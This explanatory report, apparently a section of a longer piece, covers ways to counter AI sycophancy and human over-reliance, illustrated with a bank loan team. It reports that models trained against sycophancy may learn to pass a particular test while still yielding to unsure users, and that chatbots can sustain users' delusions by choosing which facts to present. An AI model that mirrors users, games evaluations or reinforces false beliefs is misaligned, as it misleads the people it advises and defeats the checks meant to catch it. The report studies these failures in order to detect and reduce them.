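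This remedy can fail, as it did with Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users. With the worked examples, its score was −0.37, meaning it said "yes" less than half as often when the user favoured yes as when the user opposed it. An assistant that contradicts the analyst whatever she says still lets her opinion determine its answer. The opinion-shift test would show this as a negative score.

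Developers can also train models against mirroring, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but the models may learn to pass a particular test. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examined 106 models and found that many resisted a user who sought agreement by adding "right?". The same models agreed when the user stated the same preference without the tag, and they agreed more with users who sounded unsure. Bhalla and Gligorić found the opposite effect of confidence, so developers can't assume that testing should always focus on how models respond to the most confident users.

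If a developer trains a model on requests worded like the test, the model will appear free of sycophancy while it still gives way to a tentative user. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* recommends new wording for every release, with hints in both directions. The tests should also cover different subjects, because a good average could hide a weak area. In the medical trials by Ping and colleagues, the sycophancy rate was 16.6% on questions about epidemiology and risk factors and no more than 5.5% in any other category.

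Long conversations need separate tests. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) provides one with 16 scenarios in which a user's delusion develops over 12 turns. A judge model scores whether the chatbot confirms the delusion, helps the user do something harmful or steps in to protect them. Training a chatbot to be truthful isn't enough to prevent false beliefs, since *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* shows that a chatbot can sustain one by selecting which facts to present.

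### Retraining on checked answers

A company that trains its assistant on staff decisions can replace some of those decisions with answers that someone has verified independently. Suppose, as before, that the analyst is right 70% of the time, the first AI is right 80% of the time and mirrors her 60% of the time, and she switches in 80% of disagreements. If each new version copies their joint decisions, its accuracy sinks towards 70%. If the bank verifies a random fifth of the training answers and corrects any that are wrong, accuracy settles at about 78%:

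q = 0.8 × [0.70 + 0.32 × (q − 0.70)] + 0.2 × 1, which gives q ≈ 0.78

The calculation assumes that each version is as accurate as the answers it learns from.

Verifying cases takes time and money, and some outcomes can't be known. A bank, for example, doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The sample of cases to verify must be random, because staff who chose them would probably skip the ones where everyone agreed. Retraining is failing if the assistant's accuracy on verified cases falls while its agreement with staff stays high.

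### Teaching people to prompt

Users can weaken the model link themselves by learning to keep their assumptions out of their requests. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested such training with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items for imagined survival scenarios, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final one. They did this twice before the training and twice after. The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched an expert's top six items, with more weight on the highest places.

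People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. On average, a person's first ranking included 2.2 items that weren't in the expert's top six, and each additional one was associated with 0.26 more such items in the assistant's recommendations. Advice that repeated all of a person's wrong items scored 0.39 lower than advice that repeated none, and the person's final ranking scored 0.09 lower. These are correlations, and both the person and the model could have chosen a useless item because it looked useful. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a model may reuse items because they are prominent in the conversation, even if it has no tendency to please the user.

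Everyone watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy. Then 28 people watched a second video with five general tips on clear prompting, while the other 32 watched one with five tips against sycophancy, such as removing their own assumptions, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. Compared with the change in the general group, the anti-sycophancy tips cut by about three-quarters the odds that the assistant would put a wrong item where the user had put it (odds ratio 0.26, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.73).

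But the assistant still included the users' wrong items about as often, and final rankings didn't improve significantly. The group given the anti-sycophancy tips had also started with wrong rankings that matched the assistant's more closely, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal. No group went without training, so the experiment can't show whether the first video helped. Training is cheap, but employers should judge it by whether mistakes stop carrying over into the assistant's answers, since staff may write better prompts and still get their own errors back.

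### Answering first and seeing outcomes

The simplest way to break the loop at the user link is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. The analyst then has to read the file, and the bank gets a record of how accurate she is without help. However, she loses the time the assistant would have saved. The method has failed if she starts entering quick guesses, which would show up as falling accuracy or very short reading times.

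Outcome feedback gives an analyst a reason to change how much she relies on the assistant. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answers became much less willing to follow an AI that was always wrong. A bank can give its analysts similar feedback by mixing closed loans into their ordinary work and revealing each loan's outcome after they decide. The feedback is failing if analysts see the assistant make repeated mistakes in one kind of case and still accept its answers there.

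### Assistance that adjusts to trust

Prompts to check an AI's answer can become routine if they appear every time. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried showing them only when a user's trust was very high or very low. Participants worked through 30 problems. They answered each one, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

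Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the AI explain why its answer might be right when trust was below 5, and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

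They tested the combination with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. When people disagreed with the model and their trust was very low or very high, the adaptive version raised final accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. People with low trust rejected 44.4% of the model's correct answers instead of 65.1%, and people with high trust accepted 42.4% of its wrong answers instead of 56.4%. In a separate experiment, a forced ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help when trust was low.

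This assistant gives more counterarguments to its own answers as the user's trust rises, which is the opposite of mirroring. Timing seems to matter, since doctors who saw supporting explanations on every case became less accurate, and constant counterarguments left highly trusting users of an overconfident AI worse off than no intervention did.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on knowing how much someone trusts the assistant. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few employees would tolerate. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from past interactions, no method scored above 0.5 for detecting high or low trust, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A wrong estimate could make the assistant undermine good advice for someone who already doubts it. High trust may also be justified if the AI is much better than the user. Srinivasan and Thomason also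 acknowledge that a company could use trust estimates to manipulate people.

### Calibration with a contextual bandit

Another approach leaves trust as an attitude out of it and predicts whose answer to follow. A *contextual bandit* is an algorithm that chooses an option from the details of a case, sees the reward and adjusts its later choices. In Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, the details include the opinions of the person and the AI. The algorithm estimates the best answer and marks each opinion as one to trust or distrust, depending on whether it matches. The measure of miscalibration is the reward lost:

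T = total reward from the best possible decisions − total reward the team received

Henrique and Santos replayed data from three earlier studies. In one, endoscopists with AI help had been right in about 85% of 8,619 diagnoses, and the best algorithm would have been right in about 96%. The 96% may overstate how well the method works, because the diagnoses covered only 504 lesions, so the algorithm could have learned about a lesion from one doctor's result and used it on the next doctor's. A bank would have less opportunity to reuse results this way, since it mostly sees new applicants.

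Choosing the wrong algorithm also hurt performance. A decision tree did best on data about defendants' risk of breaking their release terms, but did worse than the human-AI teams on the other two datasets. No live users saw the indicator, so nobody knows whether people would follow it. They might trust it too much or too little, as they can with the AI itself. The method also assumes that each outcome is available immediately and is accurate. It would be failing if its recommendations produced worse results than the team's own decisions on new cases.

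### The risk of ignoring good advice

Measures that make people more careful may also make them reject good advice. Someone who has written down an answer may be reluctant to give it up, even when the AI is right. The ChatBench workers answered first and gave the AI too little weight, as did clinicians in several of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. Those studies had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they don't show that answering first was the cause. *From Tool to Teammate* did compare the two orders, and clinicians who answered first scored 3 points lower, though the gap could be due to chance.

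The joint-accuracy formula shows when the objection matters. Suppose reliance has lowered the accuracy of the analyst's first answers to 58%, and she switches in 80% of disagreements with an assistant that is right 80% of the time. If it never mirrors her, the pair is right 75.6% of the time. Answering first might restore her own accuracy to 70%, but the pair would then do better than before only if she still switched in more than 56% of disagreements:

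0.70 + r × (0.80 − 0.70) > 0.756

If the assistant mirrors her 60% of the time, the pair starts at 65%, and answering first helps even if she never switches. Caution is therefore most useful with an assistant that mirrors its user. After fixing the mirroring, an employer should watch for staff who reject too many correct answers.

### A choice for a loan team

Suppose ten analysts review 2,000 loan applications a year and learn the outcomes a year later. Each analyst is right 70% of the time. The AI assistant repeats the analyst's verdict on 60% of files. On the other 40%, it answers on its own and is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the analyst's.

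The delay rules out a bandit that learns from live decisions. It also makes trust-adaptive assistance a poor fit, since the analysts' trust would seldom reflect real results. Training in prompting is affordable, but there is little evidence that it works. The team's best first step is to have the analyst and the assistant judge each application separately. Software would send the application documents to the assistant without the analyst's notes, and hide its verdict until she had recorded hers. If they disagreed, a colleague would read both sets of reasons, without knowing which came from the AI, and decide.

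| | Assistant mirrors on 60% of files | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Files on which they agree | 85% | 62% |
| Chance that an agreed verdict is right | 76% | 90% |

Agreement becomes much better evidence, and the team can spend its time on the 38% of files in dispute. If the colleague settles 75% of those correctly, final accuracy is 84.5%, higher than the assistant's alone. If the colleague gets fewer than 63% right, the team would do better to accept the assistant's answer in every dispute. At 20 minutes each, 760 disputes a year would take about 250 hours.

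The team should also mix in 200 closed loans a year and reveal each loan's outcome after the decision. The team should avoid companies whose collapse made the news, because the assistant may have learned about the collapse in training. Closed loans don't show which refused applicants would have repaid, so they can show too much optimism more easily than too much caution. For current loans, missed instalments would give an earlier but less certain signal.

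Every quarter, the team would look for three problems:

| Check | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion-shift test on requests from different analysts | Answers lean towards the view of whoever prepared the request | Standardise the documents |
| Disputes on closed loans | Colleagues reject most of the assistant's correct answers | Show them its record in disputes |
| Analysts' first answers on closed loans | Accuracy falls below its level before the assistant arrived | Assign more files without the assistant |

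Fifty closed loans a quarter would measure the analysts' accuracy only to within about 13 percentage points, and 200 loans over a year would measure it to within about 6. The team should therefore act on a small decline only if it persists. When the first year's outcomes arrive, the bank can use them to retrain the assistant. Until then, the bank should keep the team's verdicts out of the training data.
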